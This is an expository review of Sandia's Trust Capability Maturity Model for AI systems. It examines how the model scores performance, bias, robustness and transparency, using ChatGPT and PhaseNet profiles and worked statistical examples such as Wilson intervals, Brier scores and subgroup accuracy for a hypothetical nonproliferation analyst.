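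The profile's scores cover only the early step of finding seismic phases. Readers could easily miss this, because the paper's abstract describes the task as categorising the sources of seismic events, for example telling an earthquake from an explosion. An analyst who wants to identify explosions would need a separate assessment.

Adding up the levels would give ChatGPT 10 and PhaseNet 8, even though ChatGPT's profile contains no measurement of accuracy on the target task. PhaseNet's three scores of 1 may matter little to a seismologist who writes Python and works offline with public data, but they would be serious for a member of the public who wanted earthquake alerts.

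### What still applies to ChatGPT

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with newer models, so the ChatGPT profile is now a historical record. Some of its evidence was specific to GPT-4, including the two rankings and the findings about bias and robustness. The strength of the guardrails can also change with each release.

Other evidence concerned OpenAI's policies on releasing weights, disclosing training data, publishing red-teaming results and processing users' questions on its own computers. A new model doesn't change these policies by itself. Usability depends mainly on the product around the model, and the lack of a nuclear science test will remain until someone writes and runs one.

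If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with a model that answered every nuclear science question correctly, but nobody had tested it on those questions and the policies and interface had stayed the same, the profile would still be 2, 2, 1, 2, 3. A weaker model with public weights, running on the analyst's own network, could score higher for transparency and would not send her questions to an outside company. She might reasonably prefer it for confidential work, but the profiles would not show how much accuracy she would lose.

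### High levels for poor systems

Like model validation in the PCMM, the performance dimension does not measure how good the results are. With a recall of 0.40 ± 0.05, PhaseNet would have missed most of the phases but still met the same criteria and received the same 3. That 3 is the highest score in PhaseNet's profile, and it could badly mislead a reader who doesn't see the recall figure beside it.

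A high performance level does not mean high performance, but some other dimensions do rate quality. A 3 for usability means the interface is good, and a 3 for safety and security requires strong guardrails. Readers who assume that every dimension works the same way might wrongly doubt that a 3 for usability means a good interface or, more dangerously, take a 3 for performance to mean that the system is accurate.

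### The effect of one missing test

PhaseNet scored 1 for bias and robustness, the same score it would have received if nobody had examined either. Researchers had identified several sources of bias and measured bias in the data, but level 2 requires estimates of both bias and robustness, and nobody had estimated robustness.

An earlier version of the scale would have kept them apart. Steinmetz (2024), in *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, presented a poster with seven dimensions, in which bias was separate from robustness and safety from security. On that scale, level 2 for bias requires only "some consideration", so PhaseNet would presumably have scored at least 2 for bias and 1 for robustness. If a combined level requires a system to meet the criteria for both parts, the combined score is the lower of the two:

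combined level = min (bias level, robustness level)

Five dimensions make the profile shorter, but the reader can no longer see which part is weak. ChatGPT's score for safety and security has the same problem. Its guardrails met a level 3 criterion, but weaknesses in confidentiality and openness kept the combined score at 2. Everyone sees that same score, although a school choosing a chatbot for pupils might care mostly about the guardrails and a weapons laboratory mostly about confidentiality.

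A reasonable argument for the strict rule is that if assessors gave partial credit, a developer could run the easy tests, skip the one most likely to go badly and still report a respectable level. Under the strict rule, skipping a test lowers the score. But a low score can mean either that nobody has looked at the dimension or that one test is missing, and readers can tell which only from the short notes in the published profiles.

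### One expert's judgement

The TCMM relies on a single expert, although Sandia's revised PCMM called for a team. Several of the TCMM's criteria also leave room for disagreement. It doesn't define exactly when guardrails become "strong" or when an interface becomes intuitive, and another expert could have made some of the decisions in the published examples differently.

ChatGPT's score of 2 for bias and robustness is based partly on its rank in the LMSYS arena, which records which answers people prefer. The ranking is weak evidence of robustness, since people can prefer a system whose answers change when they reword the question. Steinmetz and colleagues also cite studies that looked at bias and robustness more directly, so the score may still be right, but another expert might have left the ranking out.

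The usability score of 3 is also open to question. It is based on general features of ChatGPT, such as its interface and the option to customise it, and the paper reports no test with nonproliferation analysts. Level 3 requires a system to be mature enough for full usability testing, but not to have passed it. Experts might disagree about whether ChatGPT's popularity is sufficient or whether they should first watch some analysts use it.

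Some criteria also depend partly on the judgement of the organisation that would use the system. For example, an agency might count OpenAI as a trusted party if it has a contract that protects its data, but might not without one. GPT-4 would have scored 2 either way because its training data is private, but this decision could determine another system's level.

If two experts agreed on each of the TCMM's five dimensions 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce the same full profile only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). No published study appears to have had several experts independently score the same system with the TCMM, so the real rate of agreement is unknown.

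### How the developers defend it

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge the subjectivity and attribute it to making the scale broad enough for many kinds of system. Criteria that fit both a chatbot and a seismic detector can't specify the exact tests for either. They also accept that no single maturity model can suit every application, and that a system may need a new assessment for each use, since each assessment scores it for one target task.

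Steinmetz and colleagues' main reply is that the TCMM should prompt and structure a conversation between developers and users about what a task needs and what it would take to meet those needs, without all of them first having to understand an entire AI risk management framework. They report finding the scale "tremendously useful" in such conversations, but give no details that would let a reader judge that claim.

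This is a good answer for some of the proposed uses. If a developer and a customer disagree about whether a system deserves a 2 or a 3 for transparency, their argument may bring out what the customer needs to understand. The PCMM's participants had a similar experience.

It is less convincing when somebody reads the profile alone. The paper also proposes that users consult the TCMM to calibrate their trust or decide which system to use. If one expert scores system A and a stricter expert scores system B, the user may choose A because its expert was more lenient.

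### From a profile to a decision

Even a perfectly accurate profile might not lead to appropriate reliance. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), by other researchers at Sandia, proposes that people weigh how trustworthy a system seems against what they expect to happen without it, which the paper calls perceived risk. Someone can judge the system correctly and still make the wrong decision by misjudging the alternative.

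In one of their examples, a driver has left enough time to get to work by her usual route. Her outdated navigation system suggests local roads, which might be faster but might be congested by the time she gets there. She would do better to ignore it. She might understand the system's weaknesses perfectly and follow it anyway because she has too little confidence in her own judgement of the traffic. She could also judge both routes correctly and still choose badly because of how she weighs the chance of arriving early against the chance of arriving late.

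The nonproliferation analyst could make the same mistakes. She might learn from the profile that nobody has tested ChatGPT on nuclear science, and still use its answer because she underrates her own knowledge or overestimates how long a check would take. The TCMM addresses only her view of the system. To help with the rest of the decision, a report would need information about the alternative, such as how often analysts get similar questions right without the system.

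In a direct test, some analysts would see the profile and others only the performance figures, and researchers would compare how often each group followed the system's right and wrong answers. No such study of the TCMM appears to exist, and one would be hard to run in national security, the setting for which Sandia built the scale. Stracuzzi and Speed point out that researchers in that field often lack the correct answers needed to judge a decision, and that laboratory studies may not carry over to work where mistakes have much worse consequences.

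### How later papers use the TCMM

Later papers have mostly cited the TCMM as background. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (Ogot, 2025) proposes eight levels for how people and organisations take up AI, from first curiosity to contributing to society. Ogot groups the TCMM with models that assess AI systems from the outside and contrasts them with a model of users' development. Ogot also cites the TCMM to support the idea that maturity models can help organisations show how they meet rules such as the EU's AI Act. The TCMM might help organise evidence of compliance, but its levels don't correspond to legal requirements.

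*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) is closer to the TCMM's subject. It presents a chatbot that continually estimates the system's trustworthiness and the user's trust, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and responds when the gap between the two estimates is too large. Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law while a hidden observer introduced faults and corrections and recorded the evidence about the system.

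Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness to 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They estimated participants' initial trust from a questionnaire, and it averaged 0.658. The gap of 0.267 was far larger than the allowed 0.06 to 0.08, so the chatbot classified all 15 people as trusting it too little before they had asked it anything, when it had no evidence of how well it would do their tasks.

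The TCMM guards against this mistake by not counting general test results as task-specific evidence, which is why GPT-4's rankings scored only a 2. Ding and colleagues did not test the TCMM, but the difficulty they had supports that part of its design. They also note that it specifies how to communicate trustworthiness but not how to choose a starting estimate. An assessor could not get this estimate by converting a level into a number, because a system that scores a 2 for performance could have almost any accuracy.

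Their results also raise a doubt about one item in ChatGPT's profile, which lists warnings to the user as evidence under bias and robustness. When the chatbot in the study estimated that someone trusted it too much, it displayed a warning to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. On 21 of the 26 occasions when this warning appeared alone, its estimate of the person's trust did not change. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't establish that such warnings are useless. But an assessor who gives credit for a warning should at least ask whether anyone has checked that users respond to it.

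## Reporting performance, bias and robustness

The nonproliferation analyst needs to know how often the system answers nuclear science questions correctly, and which questions it is likely to get wrong. The TCMM covers the first under performance characterisation and the second under bias and robustness quantification.

### Levels of performance characterisation

The criteria in this table come from Steinmetz and colleagues. The tests are invented examples for the analyst's task.

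| Level | Criteria | A test that would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance is unknown or unknowable | None |
| 2 | Someone has measured performance on at least one task similar to the target task | A score on a public set of science questions |
| 3 | People have systematically evaluated the target task and estimated at least one relevant measure of uncertainty | Several hundred nuclear science questions taken from real reports, with an interval around the accuracy |
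| 4 | They know performance on every relevant dimension, have estimated the uncertainty and its sources with known confidence, and have measured how well the user does her own task | The level 3 test repeated with other questions and software, plus a trial in which analysts evaluate reports with and without the system |

The "relevant dimensions" at level 4 are mostly different kinds of error. A seismologist may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one explosion, so she needs separate rates for false alarms and missed explosions, which a single accuracy figure would combine. The analyst might want separate rates for wrong figures, invented references and refusals to answer.

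### From a public benchmark to the target task

A level 2 score is useful only if a system that does well on the public questions also does well on the analyst's. This depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when the link between the test and the real task is weak. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

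Gains on a test can fail to transfer to other subjects, partly because of the test's mix of questions. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. A system that improved only at mathematics could therefore gain up to 41 percentage points without getting any better at nuclear science.

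An assessor can check whether results on a public benchmark transfer to her target questions by running several systems on the benchmark and on a smaller set of those questions, then seeing whether the systems that do better on one also do better on the other. In measurement theory, this is a test of convergent validity. Its counterpart, discriminant validity, requires tests of different abilities to give different results. If a "science" score correlates more closely with a reading comprehension score than with other science scores, it is probably measuring reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

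Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the score then partly reflects memory. NuclearQA, the 100-question set that could have improved ChatGPT's level, is public and so has this problem. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that might help. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, experts in a field contribute questions that developers never see, and NIST tests leading models on them and sends back the results. A nuclear agency could presumably get a level 3 test of several models this way without publishing anything sensitive.

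The assessor also has to test the model with the software the analyst will use around it. This software, often called a harness, controls which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the test organiser's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. With OpenAI's harness and the model's reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7%. Many people compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, even though the older model had used the standard harness. If a report names only the model, its performance figure could be off by more than 30 points for someone using a different harness.

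### How uncertain an accuracy figure is

Suppose an assessor asks the system 100 nuclear science questions and it gets 80 right. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval estimates how far the true accuracy could be from the one measured. With p as the share of right answers, n as the number of questions and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

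[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( (p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / n ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.80 and n = 100, the middle of the interval is (0.80 + 0.019) ÷ 1.038 ≈ 0.789. The interval extends 0.081 ÷ 1.038 ≈ 0.078 on either side, so it runs from about 71% to 87%. If many assessors each drew 100 questions from the same pool and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses the same formula with z = 1.645, which gives 90% intervals.

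Quadrupling the number of questions to 400 narrows the interval by only about half. With 320 correct answers, it runs from about 76% to 84%.

A simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. For 80 out of 100 it gives 72% to 88%, which is close enough, but it is unreliable on small tests. If a system gets all 20 of 20 questions right, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's gives 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that on small datasets the simple intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, though better methods are readily available. Specialised tests such as NuclearQA tend to be small, so the choice of interval matters more for the analyst than for someone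 using a benchmark with thousands of questions.

Many evaluations report no uncertainty intervals. Assessors have little excuse for omitting them, because the free software package *evalci* (2026) calculates them from ordinary test results, using only statistical methods that are decades old.

An interval also depends on which kind of accuracy it describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The analyst needs generalised accuracy because she will ask new questions. Its interval is wider because it allows for chance in which questions the test included. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.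 One system may therefore beat another on the test without good evidence that it would do better on her questions.

PhaseNet's uncertainty came from an ensemble instead. When several models analyse the same recordings, the spread of their results shows how much an answer depends on which model was trained, which the Wilson interval doesn't measure. But models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes, so their close agreement may make the system look more certain than it should. Users of a commercial chatbot can't retrain it to build an ensemble. They can ask it the same question several times, but that only shows whether its answers are stable.

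No uncertainty interval accounts for every source of variation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge among the factors that can change how systems rank. To reach level 4, an assessor would have to vary these and estimate how much each contributes. Few assessors could do this today. When NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent practices for valid evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

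### Confidence in single answers

An interval of 71% to 87% applies to the system as a whole, so it can't help the analyst decide whether to trust the half-life on her screen. For that she needs a confidence figure with each answer, and evidence that these figures match how often the answers are correct.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for an agent's confidence. It should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so that users can use it to tell them apart.

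Two hypothetical systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. System A gives every answer 80% confidence. System B gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, 76 of which are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can use only B's confidence to decide which answers to check. If she accepts B's 80 confident answers and works out the other 20 herself with her usual 60% accuracy, she gets 76 + 12 = 88 correct. With A, she has no way to choose which answers to check, and accepting them all gives her 80 correct.

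The Brier score covers both requirements. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and A scores 0.16 while B scores 0.07. A report that gave only the calibration error would show zero for both A and B.

The TCMM does not make clear whether level 3 requires a measure of uncertainty for a system's overall performance or for each answer. An interval around the overall accuracy seems to satisfy the wording, "at least one metric of uncertainty relevant to the target task". But Steinmetz and colleagues note as a shortcoming of ChatGPT that it gives no uncertainty figures to a user who asks a scientific question, which suggests that they also had single answers in mind. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about a system that reports only one kind of uncertainty, so the profile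 should name the kind measured.

### Measuring the user and the system together

Level 4 also requires measuring how well the user does her own task with the system's help. The system's accuracy can't substitute for this measurement. In the invented example of the analyst's 100 questions, she answered 74, 78 or about 87 correctly with the same system, depending on what she had read about it.

In a suitable trial, analysts would judge whether site visit reports are consistent with nonproliferation agreements, with only one of two groups using the system. The researchers would need to know the right judgement for each report, so they could write reports with planted inconsistencies.

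Such a trial needs many analysts. Suppose analysts judge correctly 78% of the time alone and 87% of the time with the system. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 275 judgements in each group. If each analyst judged ten reports, that would take about 28 analysts per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Few agencies could spare so many, which is probably one reason Steinmetz and colleagues describe level 4 as aspirational for many current systems.

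Evaluators are moving towards testing AI systems in real-world use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a programme that adds field tests with human users to ordinary model testing. NIST (2026) has also published TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems by their real-world outcomes.

A trial could also show whether confidence figures help. *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a study plan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, concludes from earlier research that it is unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from AI models. It proposes to interview some of them. B's eight extra correct answers depend on the analyst checking the low-confidence answers.

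### Right once and right every time

Accuracy on a single try doesn't show whether the system would be right again if the analyst repeated the question or reworded it slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this.

The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The developers wanted questions that were simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

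The evaluation covered 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, all five could solve every family of question variants. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat, the five averaged only 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do with retries and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

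To pass a family of questions, a model had to answer each of its four variants correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of families. The best models passed 86%, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. Visual perception errors, mostly about position or counting, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This finding is useful in a trustworthiness report because users can act on a warning about questions that involve counting objects in pictures.

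Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so the exam contains more questions likely to cause errors than ordinary work does, and the 86% doesn't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. Most of the errors also involved images, while the analyst asks about text. She can apply the method to her work, but not the figure.

An assessor could test a system by writing 25 nuclear science questions in four versions each and asking every version four times. The 100 versions would give less information than 100 separate questions, because a system that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by treating each family of versions as a unit when they calculate their intervals, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If the system passed 20 of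 the 25 families, the Wilson interval would run from about 61% to 91%.

Rojas also points out that small error rates compound when a task has many steps. If a briefing depends on ten answers and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 74%.

NIST's statistical report describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on two tests, one of word problems about small tables and the other of judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to do consistently well or consistently badly on any one table problem, but their results on the same logic problem varied more between tries. Asking twice would therefore expose many of the logic errors, but a user who asked twice about a table would often get the same wrong answer.

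### Levels of bias and robustness

Bias in the TCMM covers systematic errors such as treating groups of people unfairly or missing more seismic events in one region than in another. These errors can come from the training data, for example from where the sensors were, or from the model's design. Robustness concerns how a system handles changes to its input, such as a reworded question or a noisier signal.

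| Level | Criteria | A test that would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has measured or considered bias or robustness | None |
| 2 | People have identified the major sources of bias, and have measured bias and robustness along at least one relevant dimension each | Accuracy by topic, and accuracy before and after rewording |
| 3 | They have systematically measured several dimensions for the target task. Users know the sources and sizes of known biases, and when to use or avoid the system | Accuracy by topic, language and type of source. Tests with rewordings, changed units and irrelevant details. A written statement of limits |
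| 4 | They have measured all known relevant dimensions and estimated the error that each known source of bias causes. Users and developers have a way to investigate new problems, with criteria for retraining | The level 3 tests for every known dimension, a breakdown of errors by cause, and a rule such as retraining if accuracy on any topic falls below 75% |

To reach level 3, a developer must measure its system and communicate the results. One that ran every test but kept the results private would stay at level 2, which seems right for a scale meant to help users.

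### Results for subgroups

Suppose a test has 900 questions about common reactor types and 100 about rare ones. The system correctly answers 846 of the common questions (94%) and 60 of the rare ones (60%). Its overall accuracy is 90.6%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to 92%. The interval is narrow and correct, but it would badly mislead an analyst who specialises in the rare types, where the system's accuracy is only 60%.

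The average also depends on the share of questions that fall in each subgroup. If half of an analyst's questions concerned rare reactors, she could expect about 77% overall. If an assessor reports both subgroup figures, each user can work out the average for her own workload.

Rare cases are usually scarce in test sets too. Suppose the assessor had only 20 rare questions and the system got 12 right. That is still 60%, but the interval now runs from about 39% to 78%. The analyst can conclude that the system is worse on rare reactors, because even 78% is far below 94%. She can't tell whether it gets one rare question in five wrong or three in five. The smaller sample also raises the overall accuracy to 858 ÷ 920, or 93.3%, although the system is no better. So the assessor should collect extra rare cases, report them separately, and weight them by how often they occur when calculating overall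 accuracy.

The full set of 1,000 questions also illustrates the level 4 concept of error contributed by a source of bias. The system made 54 errors on common questions and 40 on rare ones. If it had been right 94% of the time on the rare ones as well, it would have made only 6 errors on them. The weakness on rare reactors therefore accounts for 34 of the 94 errors, or about 36%.

An assessor who splits the results many ways will find some differences by chance. With 20 subgroups, the chance that at least one 95% confidence interval misses the true value is about 64%, even if the intervals are independent and correctly calculated. Assessors can guard against this by choosing the subgroups before looking at the results and checking any surprising weakness with new questions.

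Withholding information about which groups people belong to doesn't make a system treat those groups equally. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which chatbots guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit posts. A chatbot could therefore respond differently to an analyst who writes in non-native English, even if nobody has told it where she is from. The assessor has to compare results between groups to find out whether this happens.

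### Changes to the input

Steinmetz and colleagues require anyone testing robustness to specify the performance measure, the changes to make and how much of a drop in performance is acceptable. For PhaseNet, they suggest starting with noise. A researcher could add increasing amounts of noise to recordings whose phases are already known and find the noise level at which recall drops below an acceptable level. A seismologist could then compare that noise level with the noise at her own stations.

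Rabanser and colleagues test how systems that take instructions in words and use other software respond to three kinds of change. They reword the instructions without changing the meaning, alter the surroundings (for example, reordering the fields in a database), and make tools fail. The score for each change is accuracy after it divided by accuracy before it. If a system falls from 80 right answers to 72 when an assessor rewords the questions, its score is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. They tested 15 models and concluded that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a measure that combines robustness with consistency and predictability.

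When both tests use the same 100 questions, comparing the answers one by one can give stronger evidence of fragility than comparing the two totals. Suppose the score drops from 80 to 72. This could look like noise, since the two Wilson intervals (71% to 87% and 62% to 80%) overlap. But suppose the assessor finds that 10 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

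The ratio can also hide instability. If rewording made 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay at 80 and the ratio would be 1.0, even though the system's answers to a fifth of the questions would have changed for no good reason. Humanity's First Exam would detect this because it requires a model to get every variant of a question right. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency can hide errors. A report needs to give accuracy alongside either figure.

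### A statement of when not to use the system

Level 3 requires developers to tell users the domain and conditions in which they should and should not use the system. Developers draw this guidance from the subgroup and robustness results. For the invented reactor system, the statement might be: "Use for questions in English about common reactor types. Do not use for rare types, where it was right on 60 of 100 test questions."

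Users have to be able to recognise the conditions in which a system is weak before they rely on an answer. A warning that the system is weak on "questions unlike its training data" doesn't help an analyst who doesn't know what was in the data. Advice to be careful with difficult questions isn't much better. When NIST analysed 22 language models on a set of hard science questions, the questions' difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had given them. An analyst who relies on her own sense of difficulty would often check the wrong answers.

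A statement of limits also has to cover what the system does outside them. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) lists requirements for AI-enabled systems that include defining how the system operates beyond the model's safe bounds and how to monitor its performance so that people know when to retrain it. The reactor system could, for example, refuse questions about rare types or send them to a specialist, which is safer than relying on every user to remember the warning.

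### One level for bias and robustness

Steinmetz and colleagues put bias and robustness in one dimension because they consider the two intertwined and wanted a scale short enough to explain to non-experts, ideally within an hour-long meeting. Bias and robustness can indeed overlap. If a seismic detector trained on stations in northern Italy misses events in the south, people could describe that fault either as regional bias or as a lack of robustness to a change of region.

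A system can also lack robustness without being biased, or the reverse. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time on every topic but drops to 60% when users word their questions awkwardly. Another is right 94% of the time on common reactors and 60% on rare ones, however people word their questions. Users of the fragile system should word questions carefully and ask more than once. Those precautions wouldn't help users of the biased system, who should avoid relying on it for rare reactors. Both systems could have the same level, so the analyst couldn't tell from the level which precaution to take.

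The criteria also changed when the dimensions were merged. In Steinmetz's 2024 poster, the top level for bias required developers to have minimised the error, and the top level for robustness required continuous testing. The 2025 version requires developers to measure and estimate the error but not to minimise it. This better suits a scale of how thoroughly people have examined a system, but it means a heavily biased system could reach level 4 if its developers had documented the bias well enough.

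Robustness also overlaps somewhat with performance characterisation. When Steinmetz and colleagues sorted the factors in earlier trust frameworks, they placed reliability and variability under both dimensions. A result like the 86% from Humanity's First Exam combines repeats, which belong more naturally under performance, with variants, which belong under robustness. An assessor might count it as evidence for both, as if it came from two separate tests. Reporting separate figures for repeats and variants would avoid this.

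A practical compromise is to keep the single level and print the bias and robustness results on separate lines beneath it. This adds little length and restores most of the information lost in the merger.

### Whether all relevant dimensions can be known

Level 4 refers to "all known relevant dimensions". The word "known" makes the criterion achievable, but it also means that a team that has thought of three ways its system might be biased has less to measure than a team that has thought of twenty. An assessor should therefore ask how the team looked for dimensions and whether anyone outside the team helped.

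Anthis and colleagues argue that a complete assessment of a general-purpose model is impossible even in principle. They consider group fairness, which requires some measure, such as the rate of false alarms, to be equal between groups of people. Researchers can name the decision, the applicants and the relevant attributes for a lending model. A chatbot, however, may help with hiring in one conversation and write fiction in the next, and the relevant groups and the meaning of fair treatment differ between them. Good results in one setting don't guarantee good results in another, so an assessor would have to test each combination of population, use and attribute. With 10 populations, 20 uses and 8 attributes, there are 1,600 combinations, which would require 160,000 test cases at 100 each. Those numbers are very low for a product with a billion users.

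They add that a product built from several models, as many are, may fail a fairness test even if each model passed it. Outsiders also lack the information about training data that they would need to look for hidden sources of bias.

One could object that this is too demanding. Nobody requires a car to be safe on every surface, and assessors can cover an AI system's most common uses and most harmful failures. Anthis and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend evaluations for specific contexts. Their argument is strong against claims that a general-purpose model is fair or unbiased overall, but much weaker against claims about one task.

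The TCMM makes claims about only one task. If the task is to answer English questions on nuclear science for trained analysts, an assessor might divide it into 12 topics and test 100 questions on each, a total of 1,200, which a national laboratory could manage. The list of topics could still omit something important, and analysts may start to ask about a new reactor design that no one considered when writing the test. Level 4 partly allows for this by requiring a way to investigate new problems. When an analyst finds an error that doesn't fit any known weakness, she needs somewhere to report it, and someone has to check whether it is an isolated error or the first sign of a new subgroup.

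## Reporting transparency and usability

An assessor can measure a system's accuracy without involving its users, but transparency and usability are harder to score that way because their higher levels depend on what users understand and can do.

### Levels of transparency

Steinmetz and colleagues describe transparency as a user's ability to understand and predict a system's performance, intent and reasoning. Each level includes one requirement about users' mental models (their beliefs about how the system works and when it fails) and another about the mechanism behind the system's output.

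| Level | Users' mental models | The mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The link between inputs and outputs is unknown or unknowable, and unexpected results are common | Inaccessible, for example because the weights are private |
| 2 | Users can form a coarse mental model, but get unexpected results even in core functions | Someone has studied it anecdotally |
| 3 | Users have a faithful but approximate mental model, and unexpected results are mostly in less central functions | People have studied it systematically and told users what they found |
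| 4 | Users have an accurate mental model, and can nearly always understand a result once they investigate it | People know the rationale behind the outputs and tell users |

Level 4 also requires tests with end users. Levels 2 and 3 also include claims about users' mental models but don't require testing those claims, so the expert who scores the system may have to guess. People who know a system well may be bad at guessing how a newcomer understands it.

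Whether a result is unexpected also depends on the user. If a system is weak on rare reactors, its errors may surprise an analyst in her first month but not in her sixth, even though the system is the same. A very accurate system may rarely surprise even a user who has no idea how it works.

### Four kinds of transparency

The single level covers access to the weights, study of the internal mechanism, explanations produced after the fact, and the user's ability to predict the system. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

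Access to the weights mainly helps specialists, who can run the system themselves, alter it and see what changes, as seismologists can with PhaseNet. An analyst would learn nothing from looking at billions of weights. After using ChatGPT for two years, she might know which questions it tends to get wrong, but it would still score 1 for transparency because its weights are private.

Researchers who study a model's internal mechanism try to find out what the numbers inside it do. Some look for patterns of activity that correspond to a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Others translate the model's internal state into words, then test the words by trying to reconstruct the state from them. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests that such a description may identify what is in the state without explaining why the model gave its answer.

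Explanations produced after the fact are easy to get, since a chatbot will write one for any answer. They can help the analyst check the answer even if they reveal nothing about how the system produced it. For example, if the system cites a document for a half-life, she can look up the value in that document.

Being able to predict the system is the most directly useful of the four when a user is deciding whether to accept an answer. She can learn to do this from experience or from a good statement of the system's limits, without knowing anything about how the system works.

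### Testing mental models with predictions

A researcher can test a user's mental model of a system by asking the user to predict what the system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. The same test works for a trustworthiness report. One group reads the report, another doesn't, and both predict how the system will handle new questions.

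Users can predict the answer to a yes-or-no question. For a long answer, the researcher has to ask them to predict some feature, such as whether the half-life will be correct, because nobody can predict the exact wording.

The invented analyst with 100 questions shows how to score the test. Suppose she follows an answer when she predicts that it is right and rejects it otherwise. With no report, she followed 72 right answers and rejected 2 wrong ones, so 74 of her predictions were correct. The general warning lowers this to 62, and the note on limits raises it to 90. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

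normalised gain = (accuracy with the information − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For the note, this is (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.62. For the warning, it is about −0.46, because the warning made her predictions worse. The researcher should also compare her with the simple rule of always predicting that the system will be right. That rule would score 80, so the gain from the note is 0.5 when measured against it.

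In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this kind of test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Participants made predictions without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and then with it.

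Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, a normalised gain of about 0.05. That is roughly 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence that they understood the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Their written comments suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again in the second question, but it could mislead when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the second answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

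Studies with people are slow, so researchers increasingly use other language models to make the predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a model judge is poor evidence that explanations would help the analyst.

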